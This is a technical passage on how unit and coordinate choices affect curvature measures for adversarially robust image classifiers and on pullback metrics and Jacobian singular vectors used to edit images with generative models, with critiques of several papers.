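Researchers who measure the curvature of an image classifier usually want to explain or reduce its vulnerability to adversarial attacks. The gradient approximates the classifier's response to very small changes in an image, and the more the function curves, the smaller the change at which this approximation fails. Most of this work uses raw or standardized pixel values as coordinates. An affine map relates the two, so the gradient term from the previous section vanishes when converting between them, but the size of the Hessian still depends on the unit of the pixels.

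### Dividing the Hessian by the gradient

Multiplying a function by ten multiplies its Hessian by ten, although the function is no more curved relative to its slope. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the Hessian's size by the gradient's. Their *normalized curvature* is

$$C_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

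where the numerator is the spectral norm, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $f$ is the classification loss. They also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Normalized curvature limits the error of a linear prediction. For a small displacement $\delta$ of length $r$, Taylor's theorem gives approximately

$$\frac{|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top\delta|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2\,r} \le \tfrac12\,C_f(x)\,r.$$

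The left side is the relative linearization error, which is the error divided by the largest change that the linear approximation gives for any step of the same length. For example, $f(x) = e^x$ has a normalized curvature of 1 everywhere. A step of 0.1 from $x = 0$ raises $f$by 0.105 instead of the predicted 0.1, an error of about 5%, which matches the formula.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that if the normalized curvature stays below $C$, the gradient norm grows by a factor of at most $e^{Cr}$ over a distance $r$. The function $e^x$ reaches this limit. Over a distance of $1/C$, the gradient norm can therefore grow by at most a factor of $e$.

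### Curvature times radius

Multiplying the output by a constant leaves $C_f$ unchanged, because the constant cancels. Now multiply all inputs by $c$, so that $u = cx$ and $\tilde f(u) = f(u/c)$. Each differentiation contributes a factor of $1/c$, and therefore

$$C_{\tilde f}(u) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|_2/c^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2/c} = \frac{C_f(x)}{c}.$$

Normalized curvature $C_f$ is an inverse length, so a value of 271 for pixels from 0 to 1 becomes 1.06 for pixels from 0 to 255. Whether either value is large depends on the perturbation radius $r$, measured in the same unit. Multiplying the pixel values by $c$ divides $C_f$ by $c$ and changes the radius to $cr$, so the product $C_f\,r$ stays the same. For a perturbation of length 0.1 on the first scale, or 25.5 on the second, the product is about 27.

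Checking units also reveals a mistake in the original paper. Srinivas and colleagues leave $r$ out of the denominator of the linearization error but keep the right side unchanged, so the left side of their inequality is a length and the right side is a pure number. In an appendix they say they do not "use or care about the units of curvature", only about minimizing it. Ignoring units is reasonable when comparing networks on the same inputs, but not when comparing a curvature with a radius or with a value from another paper.

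Changing an image's resolution rescales normalized curvature, just as changing units does. If we copy each pixel into an $s \times s$ block, the averaging classifier from the section on Lipschitz constants has a normalized curvature $s$ times smaller than the original network's. Euclidean distances between the enlarged images are $s$ times larger, so the product of normalized curvature and distance is again unchanged.

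The product depends on the coordinates if we rescale the inputs by different factors. At the origin, $f = x_1 + x_2 + \tfrac12x_1^2$ has a normalized curvature of 0.71. Measuring $x_2$ in a unit ten times smaller raises it to 1.00, although $f$ is linear in $x_2$. A ball of radius $r$ in the old coordinates becomes an ellipsoid in the new ones, so no single radius can compensate for the rescaling.

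### Training for low curvature

Computing the Hessian norm at every training step is expensive, so Srinivas and colleagues penalize an upper bound. For a chain of one-dimensional layers $f_1, \dots, f_L$, the bound is

$$\left|\frac{f''}{f'}\right| \le \sum_{i=1}^L \left|\frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\right|\prod_{j<i}|f_j'|.$$

A layer's curvature is an inverse length, measured in the units of that layer's input. Multiplying it by the slopes of the earlier layers converts it to the units of the network's input. A similar bound holds for wide layers, with additional factors that depend on their widths.

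Linear layers have no curvature of their own, so the method has to control the slopes of the layers and the curvature of the activation functions. It fixes the largest singular value of each convolution and fully connected layer at 1 and penalizes the slope of each batch normalization layer. As the activation function it uses a shifted SoftPlus,

$$s_0(z) = \frac1\beta\log\frac{1 + e^{\beta z}}{2},$$

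with a trainable $\beta$ that it also penalizes. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the straight line $z/2$, whereas ordinary SoftPlus goes to infinity.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 test images. The attacks change each image by at most 0.1 in Euclidean length. CURE is an earlier method that penalizes an estimate of the Hessian.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Curvature × 0.1 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
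|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 270.9 | 27.1 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 7.0 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 8.9 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 2.5 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116.3 | 11.6 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 63.8 | 6.4 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

Cutting the curvature to a quarter hardly affected ordinary accuracy and raised accuracy under attack by only two percentage points. CURE left more curvature than the low-curvature method, but its gradient was much smaller and its accuracy under attack was over 20 points higher. When the gradient was already small, reducing curvature added another 2.3 points at a radius of 0.1 and 4.6 at a radius of 0.2.

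This is roughly what one would expect from their bound on the change in loss, which is approximately

$$r\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2\left(1 + \tfrac12\,C_f(x)\,r\right).$$

In the upper bound, the size of the gradient multiplies every term, and curvature matters more as the perturbation radius grows. The bound can show that a small gradient and low curvature are together sufficient for robustness, but not that low curvature is necessary, as Srinivas and colleagues describe it. The adversarially trained network is slightly more robust than the network trained with both penalties, even though its curvature is two and a half times as high.

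Low curvature brought a larger improvement in the stability of the gradient. When the researchers added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 to the images, the relative change in the gradient was about ten times smaller for networks with both penalties than for standard ones.

The standard network uses SoftPlus with $\beta = 1000$ instead of ReLU, so its measured curvature depends partly on $\beta$. An older method that combines SoftPlus with weight decay reached a curvature of 70.4 and an accuracy of 77.4%, almost the same as the low-curvature method, and took less time to train.

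### Curvature from the loss function

Normalized curvature is unaffected by the scale of the loss, but it does depend on the scale of the logits. Suppose a classifier with two classes has linear logits, and let $z = w^\top x + b$ be the logit of the correct class minus the other. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss is $-\log p$, its gradient is $-(1-p)\,w$ and its Hessian is $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$. Hence

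$$C_f = p\,\|w\|_2.$$

For a confident correct prediction, multiplying the logits by ten makes this about ten times larger without changing any predicted label. It also shows that the loss has curvature even when the logits have none, which contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that the loss always has lower curvature than the logits.

The formula could explain two of Srinivas and colleagues' observations. They did not expect the gradient penalty to lower normalized curvature, since the measure ignores the gradient's scale. In the linear example, however, a penalty that reduces $\|w\|_2$ also lowers the curvature. Srinivas and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, based on the part of the loss Hessian that contains the gradients of the logits.

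Gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the normalized curvature of the standard network differed by only about 2.5%. In the example, the gradient and the Hessian both contain the factor $1 - p$, which is tiny on training images that the network classifies confidently. This factor cancels in the ratio of the Hessian to the gradient. If the same happens in deep networks, normalized curvature is stable largely because of the loss function.

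### Penalizing the input Hessian

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, had earlier derived a penalty from a guarantee for individual images. Let $f$ now be the margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of another class. They prove that any perturbation that changes the prediction to the other class has a length of at least

$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 + \tfrac R2 K_R}\right\},$$

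where $K_R$ is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian within a distance $R$ of the image. They state this for general $\ell_p$ norms, with the dual norm for the gradient and a matching operator norm for the Hessian.

Taking the gradient norm out of the denominator gives

$$\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac12\,R\,K_R/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

The first factor is the distance to the decision boundary if the margin is linear, and the second reduces it by an amount that depends on curvature times radius. For the one-dimensional margin $0.5 - x - 2x^2$ at $x = 0$, the linear estimate is 0.5. The slope has size 1 and the second derivative has size 4, so the guaranteed distance solves $R = 0.5/(1 + 2R)$. The solution is 0.309, which is exactly where the margin reaches zero.

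The training penalty is the gradient norm plus $\lambda_2$ times the Hessian norm, both measured at the training image. The coefficient $\lambda_2$ takes the place of $R/2$, so it is a length. Mustafa and colleagues chose $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, which corresponds to a radius of 1. If the pixel values were multiplied by 255, $\lambda_2$ would have to be 127.5 to keep the same balance between gradient and Hessian.

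To avoid computing the whole Hessian, they use ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the unit vector $v$ that the Hessian stretches most. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian and $v$, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. CURE instead uses the gradient direction for $v$, which they found often underestimates the norm considerably on MNIST.

They tested the penalty on small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, it did about as well as penalizing the gradient alone up to an attack radius of 4, and better beyond that. On Fashion-MNIST, it also did better than the gradient penalty, but worse than adversarial training up to a radius of 4. These experiments are preliminary, but as with CIFAR-100, curvature mattered most at large radii.

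### Robust networks

Adversarial training lowers curvature even without a curvature penalty. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports that the average normalized curvature of CIFAR-10 classifiers was 73.99 after standard training, and 4.32 and 1.66 after adversarial training with two different attacks. The median length of the smallest successful perturbation found was 0.09 for a network with standard training, and 0.73 and 1.01 for the two adversarially trained networks, respectively.

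Multiplying each curvature by the corresponding length gives about 6.7, 3.2 and 1.7. The calculation is rough because it combines averages with medians and assumes that both standard-training figures describe similar networks. It suggests that while curvature fell by a factor of 45, curvature relative to the distance an attacker must cover fell only by a factor of four.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the curvature of Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet. They compared standard training, adversarial training, and training with a penalty on the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm at unperturbed images. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

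| Training | Gradient norm ($\ell_2$) | Normalized curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | about 10,000 | 84.19% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 2.15 | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 0.31 | 2.17 | 77.20% | 56.16% |

Both robust networks have far less curvature than the standard one. One of them is almost five percentage points more robust than the other, although their gradient norms and curvatures hardly differ. The curvature at unperturbed images therefore cannot explain this gap.

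Changing every pixel value by the permitted maximum of 4/255 moves a 224 by 224 colour image a Euclidean distance of 6.1. The training objective of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues divides this maximum by 0.225 to convert it to standardized pixels, which makes the distance 27. Multiplying a curvature of 2.15 by the distance gives about 13 if the curvature refers to raw pixels and 58 if it refers to standardized ones. Both products are far above 1, so the Hessian at the original image is a poor guide to the network's behaviour at the edge of the permitted range.

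Two further measurements on the same networks support this. The two robust networks had similar curvature at each original image, but a short way along the line to an attacked version, curvature rose much more for the network with the gradient penalty. The researchers suggest that this network may have overfitted to unperturbed images.

They also measured a *local linearity error*. They drew two random perturbations within the limit of 4/255, evaluated the loss at a random point between them, and squared its difference from the linear interpolation. The average error was $1.86\cdot10^{-5}$ with the gradient penalty and $0.82\cdot10^{-5}$ with adversarial training, though the error varied greatly between images. Its definition includes the perturbation radius, so it doesn't depend on the pixel unit, but it depends on the scale of the loss.

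The gradient penalty worked well only with smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 6.82% accuracy under attack with ReLUs and 30.00% with GELUs, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave 31.60% with ReLUs and 32.64% with GELUs.

### The growth rate of successive derivatives

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, goes beyond second derivatives and measures how fast the derivatives grow from one order to the next. If $D^nf$ is the $n$-th derivative with respect to the input, the *curvature rate* is

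$$\lambda = \limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log\|D^nf\|.$$

Poschl estimates it for a network as the slope of $\log\|D^nf\|$ against $n$, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4. A positive value is supposed to indicate sharp, high-frequency structure, and a negative value is supposed to indicate smoothness.

The $n$-th derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega^n$ times a sine or cosine, so $\lambda = \log\omega$. Multiplying the inputs by $c$ turns the function into $\sin(\omega u/c)$, and

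$$\tilde\lambda = \log\omega - \log c.$$

The same shift applies to any function, because the $n$-th derivative is divided by $c^n$. The slope estimated from a few orders also shifts by exactly this amount. A pure tone of 440 hertz has a curvature rate of 7.9 if we measure time in seconds, 1.0 in milliseconds and −5.9 in microseconds, so whether it counts as sharp or smooth depends on the unit.

Poschl calls $\lambda$ parameterization-invariant, in contrast to measures of sharpness in weight space. This is correct for the weights, because rewriting them without changing the function leaves every input derivative the same, but it does not make $\lambda$ invariant to changes of the input coordinates. Since $e^\lambda$ is an inverse length, multiplying it by a radius $r$ removes the dependence on a unit shared by all input coordinates, as with normalized curvature.

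Poschl also wrongly equates $\lambda$ with $-\log R$, where $R$ is the radius of convergence of the function's power series. This overlooks the factor $n!$ in the $n$-th derivative. For $1/(1-x)$, the radius is 1, but the $n$-th derivative at zero is $n!$, so $\lambda$ is infinite. The paper gives infinity for this function in one place but elsewhere relies on the formula, which gives 0.

The experiments use only two datasets, MNIST and Two Moons (points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents), with 3 to 40 networks per setting. For 40 networks trained on clean Two Moons data, $\lambda$ averaged 1.98 and did not correlate significantly with test error. With 30% of the labels wrong, the estimate of $\lambda$ rose from 1.39 to 1.82 as the highest derivative order increased from 3 to 5, so it had not converged.

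On MNIST, the average curvature rate fell from about −3.0 with correct labels to −4.5 with 40% wrong labels. Lower rates went with higher test error (correlation −0.91), which Poschl attributes to underfitting. A regression on 120 Two Moons results also has a negative coefficient, but the text describes it as showing that error rises with $\lambda$.

Poschl finds that $\lambda$ is about 2 on Two Moons and −3 on MNIST, and concludes that each task has its own intrinsic curvature scale. But storing MNIST pixels as values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would lower $\lambda$ by 5.5, which is more than the difference between the tasks.

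Comparisons between networks on the same inputs are safer, because rescaling shifts every $\lambda$ by the same amount. Poschl trained MNIST networks with a penalty on the first four derivatives and compared them with networks trained by sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The penalized networks had about the same accuracy (99.27% against 99.31%) and a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy (0.0029 against 0.0040). For images near the boundary between 4 and 9, $\lambda$ was −3.28 with the penalty and −2.37 without it.

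Poschl describes this as a reduction of roughly 38% in the magnitude of curvature. But the zero of $\lambda$ depends on the unit of the pixels, so a percentage of $\lambda$ has no more meaning than a percentage of a Celsius temperature. The difference of 0.91 does not depend on the unit. It means that the factor by which each further differentiation multiplies the size of the derivative is about 60% smaller than before.

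## Singular vectors of generator Jacobians and pullback metrics

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, the *latent code*, into a picture. The entries of the code have no labels, so changing a face's age or pose requires searching for a suitable direction in the latent space. Many researchers use the leading singular vectors of a Jacobian, because a short step in these directions changes the result most. In the plank example, the singular vectors changed with the unit of length. A latent code has no physical units, so it is even less clear how to measure the length of a step.

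### Unit steps and largest changes

In the singular value decomposition of a Jacobian $J$, the first right singular vector $v_1$ is the unit-length input displacement $v$ that makes $Jv$ longest. The length of $Jv_1$ is the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, and its direction is the left singular vector $u_1$. Each later right singular vector $v_i$ is the unit-length displacement that makes $Jv$ longest among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

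For a small example, let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$, here 1.62 and 0.62, and the top input direction is about $(1,\ 1.62)$. Now record the second input in a unit ten times smaller and compensate in the network. The Jacobian becomes

$$\tilde J = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

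and with ordinary length in the new coordinates, the top direction is about $(1,\ 0.10)$. In the original units this is $(1,\ 0.01)$, almost purely the first input. The same physical change in the second input now counts as ten times as long, so a step of length one can contain only a tenth as much of it.

The top direction also depends on the output units. If we keep the original inputs but record the second output in a unit ten times smaller, the top direction becomes about $(1,\ 100)$, which lies almost entirely along the second input. The terms "unit length" and "perpendicular" therefore need a metric on the inputs, and "largest" needs one on the outputs.

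### The pullback metric

A metric $G$ on the outputs can be used to measure input displacements too. The *pullback metric*

$$J^\top G J$$

gives a displacement the length of the output change that it causes. In the example, with $G = I$, a unit change in the second input has the pullback length $\sqrt2$. In the smaller unit that displacement is $(0,\ 10)$, and its pullback length is still $\sqrt2$. Relabelling the inputs never changes a pullback length, because the output change stays the same. Displacements in a null direction of $J$ have length zero, so strictly speaking $J^\top G J$ is a metric only if $J$ has no null directions.

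But a pullback metric alone does not single out a top direction. We can rescale any displacement outside the null directions until its pullback length is one, and then they all tie. Ranking directions requires a separate metric on the inputs. With $G_{\text{in}}$ and $G_{\text{out}}$ written out, the search is for the $v$ that maximizes

$$\frac{v^\top J^\top G_{\text{out}}\,J\,v}{v^\top G_{\text{in}}\,v},$$

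and the solutions satisfy $J^\top G_{\text{out}} J v = \sigma^2 G_{\text{in}} v$. Suppose we relabel the inputs with $A$ and the outputs with $B$, and transform both metrics by the rule from the first section. The $B$ factors cancel, and both sides of the equation acquire the same factor $A^{-\top}$. The generalized singular values $\sigma$ are therefore invariant, and each direction $v$ becomes $Av$. In the example, $G_{\text{in}}$ becomes the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. The top direction is then $(1,\ 16.2)$ in the new units, which is $(1,\ 1.62)$ in the old ones, and $\sigma_1$ is again 1.62.

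Sometimes the task supplies a metric. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, study attacks on variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder compresses an image to a latent code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that code. The attacker wants a small change to the image that greatly changes the code. If the attack is limited by its Euclidean length in pixel space, then $G_{\text{in}}$ is the Euclidean metric on pixels, and the best small attack follows the top eigenvector of the encoder's pullback metric. For $G_{\text{out}}$, they consider both the Euclidean metric on the latent space and the decoder's own pullback metric, which measures a change in the code by its effect on the reconstruction.

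### Editing images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many timesteps until an image remains. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, treat the noisy image $x_t$ as the latent code, where $t$ runs from $T$ (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished image). At each timestep a network called a U-Net receives $x_t$ and predicts the noise in it. Its early layers compress the image to a set of activations $h$, the *bottleneck*, and its later layers expand them again. The Jacobian in the study links these two spaces:

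$$J = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}.$$

Park and colleagues chose the bottleneck because earlier work had found that it is locally linear and that steps in it produce meaningful edits. Their pullback metric does not involve the finished image.

The full Jacobian is too large to compute, but a power method can approximate its leading singular vectors by repeatedly applying $J$ and its transpose to a set of trial directions. Finding 50 directions took three to four minutes on one graphics card, and finding three took ten seconds.

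To edit a photograph, they run a deterministic version of the generation process backwards to find the noise that would produce it. They then generate forwards as far as a chosen timestep, compute the singular vectors, shift $x_t$ once and let the generation finish. The model needs no further training. Adding a singular vector $v$ directly sometimes produced noisy images, so they use

$$x_t + \gamma\big[\epsilon(x_t + v) - \epsilon(x_t)\big],$$

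where $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\gamma$ sets the strength. To first order, the bracket is the Jacobian of $\epsilon$ times $v$, so the actual step need not point along the singular vector. They found that this gave similar edits with better image quality, but could not explain why.

The resulting edits changed age, gender, species, facial expression and texture. The researchers named these attributes by looking at the results and had specified none of them in advance. Shifts at $t = T$ caused coarse changes, such as a different species, and shifts at $t = 0.6T$ caused fine ones, such as a different nose colour. In Stable Diffusion, which also takes a text prompt, all the leading directions computed with the prompt "lion" added lion-like features.

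As a control, they shifted images in random directions, which badly distorted them. When they projected a random direction onto the span of their 50 singular vectors, the image changed in pose without distortion. This supports the span as a whole more than the ranking of directions within it. The evidence for editing quality is a set of example images, including some failures. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man. In Stable Diffusion, some edits were abrupt, and shifts at $t = T$ often had drastic, unexpected effects.

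Park and colleagues also compared the spans of the left singular vectors, which lie in the bottleneck, across images. The spans were most similar at $t = T$ and diverged as generation proceeded. Accordingly, a direction found for one image could be transferred to another at $t = T$, but not satisfactorily at $0.6T$. With 50 image captions as prompts, similar captions gave similar spans, especially early in generation.

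### Euclidean assumptions in the study

Park and colleagues state that they assume a Euclidean metric in the bottleneck. This metric depends on how the network scales its activations. If we multiply one bottleneck channel by ten and compensate in the next layer, the rows of $J$ for that channel become ten times larger, and the top directions shift towards whatever affects it. The comparisons between spans use angles in the bottleneck, so rescaling the channels could also change the reported distances between spans, although comparisons within one model at least share the same coordinates.

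They also use a Euclidean metric on $x_t$ without acknowledging it. They write that the true metric there is "definitely not" Euclidean and introduce the pullback metric to replace it, but they then look for perpendicular unit vectors that maximize the pullback length, and both "perpendicular" and "unit" are defined by the Euclidean metric on $x_t$. They could not have used the pullback metric for this, because every unit vector would then have a pullback length of 1 and there would be nothing to maximize.

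The Euclidean metric on $x_t$ is defensible because the standard diffusion process adds independent noise of equal variance to every entry, so Euclidean length measures a displacement relative to the noise that the network learned to remove. If we mixed the colour channels and transformed the noise covariance to match, the inverse covariance would transform as a metric, and the singular vectors computed with it would describe the same displacements as before. In Stable Diffusion, however, the entries of $x_t$ are codes from a separately trained autoencoder rather than pixels, so the metric defined by equal noise in every entry depends on that autoencoder's coordinates.

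### Other Jacobians for editing

Later methods apply the same search to different pairs of spaces. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) differentiates the model's current estimate of the finished image with respect to $x_t$, so change is now measured in pixels. This map is nearly linear over a useful range, so a step of size $\lambda$ along $v_i$ changes the estimated image by about $\lambda\sigma_i$ along $u_i$, and several edits can be added together.

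*Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) starts from the bottleneck and measures the effect on a chosen region of the image, which amounts to an output metric that gives no weight to the other pixels. It uses Euclidean length in the bottleneck to define the unit step, whereas Park and colleagues used it to define the largest change. Multiplying a channel by ten, with compensation, therefore makes that channel count for more in the search by Park and colleagues and for less in this one.

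*Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) aims to vary the images that a model generates from one condition, such as the visible part of a picture that the model must complete. It computes the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to the condition and uses the span of the right singular vectors with the largest singular values.

For transferring a style, *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) starts with the difference $r$ between the desired and the current bottleneck activations. The exact direction would be

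$$J^\top r = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^\top r)\,v_i,$$

but the method keeps only the direction from the leading term. Including further terms changed the results only marginally and cost much more.

A method can make these assumptions without computing a Jacobian. *GeoEdit* (2026) perturbs a latent code with small random noise and applies principal component analysis to the resulting changes in the generated image. If the noise is independent with standard deviation $s$ in every entry, the changes have a covariance of about $s^2JJ^\top$, whose principal components are the left singular vectors of $J$. The noise covariance acts as the inverse input metric, so noise with a different covariance would give different components.

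### Latent codes are not identifiable

Research on VAEs had already raised the problem of measuring length in a latent space. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) note in *Latent Space Oddity* that latent distances lack physical units and depend on details of the network. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022) give the underlying argument in *Pulling back information geometry*. A VAE assumes that the codes $z$ follow a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal, and its decoder $f$ maps them to data. Let $g$ be any smooth invertible map that preserves this distribution. The codes $g(z)$ with the decoder $f\circ g^{-1}$ then describe the data exactly as well as $z$ with $f$, so the latent code is not *identifiable* from the data.

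These maps include more than rotations. Suppose the code has two entries, and we rotate each code about the origin by an angle of $60°\cdot(r^2 - 1)$, where $r$ is its distance from the origin. Each code keeps its distance from the origin and the map preserves areas, so the standard normal distribution stays the same. But $(1, 0)$ stays in place while $(2, 0)$ moves to $(-2, 0)$, so the distance between the two codes grows from 1 to 3. If the decoder's singular values at $(2, 0)$ were 1 and 1, they are now 8.5 and 0.12 at the code's new position, $(-2, 0)$.

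The solution in both papers is to measure lengths in the output. A path $\gamma(s)$ through the latent space, with $s$ from 0 to 1, has the length of the path that its decoded images trace:

$$\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\gamma^\top J^\top J\,\dot\gamma}\;ds.$$

This length is the same for $z$ and $g(z)$, and so is the distance between two codes, defined as the length of the shortest path. The same argument applies to the attacks that Khan and Storkey study. Replacing $z$ by $g(z)$ can change which attack counts as strongest if we measure the change in the code by ordinary latent length, but not if we measure it with the decoder's pullback metric.

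Many decoders output a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for every pixel. The 2017 paper averages the pullback metric over the noise and obtains

$$J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma.$$

The term with $J_\sigma$ lengthens paths where the uncertainty rises, so shortest paths tend to stay near the data. This works only if the standard deviation rises away from the data, which ordinary networks don't ensure. The researchers therefore replaced the part of the decoder that outputs the standard deviation with a network designed to make it rise this way, so the resulting geometry partly reflects this design.

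They tested the metric by clustering the latent codes of handwritten digits with $k$-means, using three digits at a time. The F-measure, a score for agreement with the true labels, was much higher with shortest-path distances:

| Digits | Straight-line latent distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

Measuring in the output was clearly better here than measuring in the latent space. The test does not compare different metrics on the output.

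### Pixel distance is also a choice

The pullback metric $J^\top J$ uses Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to how different two images look. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that a pullback inherits the limitations of the metric it starts from. To address this, researchers often pass the generated image through another network and measure distance in that network's activations. If $F$ is the Jacobian of this network, the metric on the latent space becomes $J^\top F^\top F J$.

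Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, compared shortest paths under two distances, using a VAE for the digits 2, 4, 5 and 7. With pixel distance, the shortest path between two codes in their example passed through several other digits. With distance between a classifier's output probabilities, the shortest path skipped several of those digits, because the classifier's output changes most when the image crosses from one class to another.

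They also measured how far straight latent lines are from being shortest paths. From random codes, they took a step of fixed latent length along the top eigenvector of the pullback metric and searched for a shorter path to the same endpoint. On average, the path they found was 10.2% shorter than the straight line. They propose comparisons of this kind for judging generators, but the result depends on the latent coordinates. Although the length of a given path is invariant, a map like the rotation above would change which paths are straight and where the step ends, and hence the percentage, without changing the model's distribution of images.

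Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, computed pullback metrics for several generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. They measured the distance between images with LPIPS, which uses the activations of a pretrained image network to approximate human judgements of similarity. The eigenvalues of the metrics spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so a few latent directions accounted for most of the change in the image.

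They then showed images from four GANs to 185 people. Participants noticed a change in 93.5% of cases for the top ten eigenvectors, 89.8% for random directions perpendicular to the leading eigenvectors, and 48.5% for the bottom ten. The steps along the top eigenvectors were 5 to 10 times shorter than the others. The metric therefore predicted visibility well. But participants found the changes along the top eigenvectors no easier to describe than those along the random directions (difficulty scores of 4.91 and 4.82 out of 9), so a direction with a large visible effect isn't necessarily interpretable.

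StyleGAN has two latent spaces, $Z$ and $W$, because its early layers convert a code in $Z$ to one in $W$. Wang and Ponce measured how similar the metric is at different positions in each space. For the same StyleGAN generators, the average correlation was 0.64 to 0.73 in $Z$ and 0.87 to 0.89 in $W$. How uniform the geometry looks therefore depends on the choice of latent coordinates.

Some researchers have instead looked for coordinates in which Euclidean distance better matches perceptual distance. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) compared latent and perceptual distances for 600 pairs of face images. The distances disagreed in an extended version of $W$ and agreed better in a learned re-encoding of that space.

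### Comparing feature metrics

Zaher and colleagues argue that the activations of ordinary image classifiers are also a poor basis for a metric, because adversarial changes that people can't see can alter them greatly. They instead use the activations of a classifier trained to resist such changes. In their StyleGAN2 interpolation examples, straight lines in latent space gave distorted intermediate images, and pixel distance gave incoherent blends. Ordinary classifier activations gave better images with some sudden changes, and the robust classifier's activations gave the smoothest transitions.

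They also tested methods for generating *counterfactuals*, altered images that a classifier assigns to a different class. REVISE penalizes pixel distance. RSGD uses a pullback metric based on pixel distance, and RSGD-C is a version that uses an ordinary classifier's features instead. Their own method, PCG, uses robust features. The table shows the average distance between the original animal photographs and their counterfactuals, measured in three ways, each with its own scale.

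| Method | Pixel distance ($\ell_2$) | Ordinary features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

REVISE makes the smallest changes in pixel distance and the largest in both feature distances. Zaher and colleagues measured the feature distances with networks other than those used to generate the images, but a distance measured with a robust network is still likely to be lower for a method based on another robust network. PCG also optimizes a whole path and starts from a real example of the target class, so its advantage may not come from the metric alone.

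RSGD and RSGD-C give a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in the metric. They score almost the same on FID, a standard measure of realism where lower is better, at 12.9 and 12.7. On a version of FID that uses robust features, they score 37.8 and 28.3. The metric used for generation therefore appears to matter more under the robust version of FID.

Feature metrics also depend on the hidden coordinates of the network that computes the features. Zaher and colleagues add up the squared distances from several layers and divide each by the number of activations in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate. This division does not correct for the scale of the activations. Multiplying one layer's activations by ten, and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by ten to compensate, would multiply the first layer's contribution by 100.

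### Distances between distributions

When a decoder outputs a probability distribution, the distance between neighbouring codes can also be measured by how much their distributions differ. The 2022 paper measures this difference with the KL divergence. For small displacements, the divergence is half the squared length under the Fisher metric $I$, so the latent space receives the pullback metric $J^\top I J$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the distribution's parameters.

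For one pixel with a normal distribution, the squared length of a small change is

$$\frac{\delta\mu^2 + 2\,\delta\sigma^2}{\sigma^2},$$

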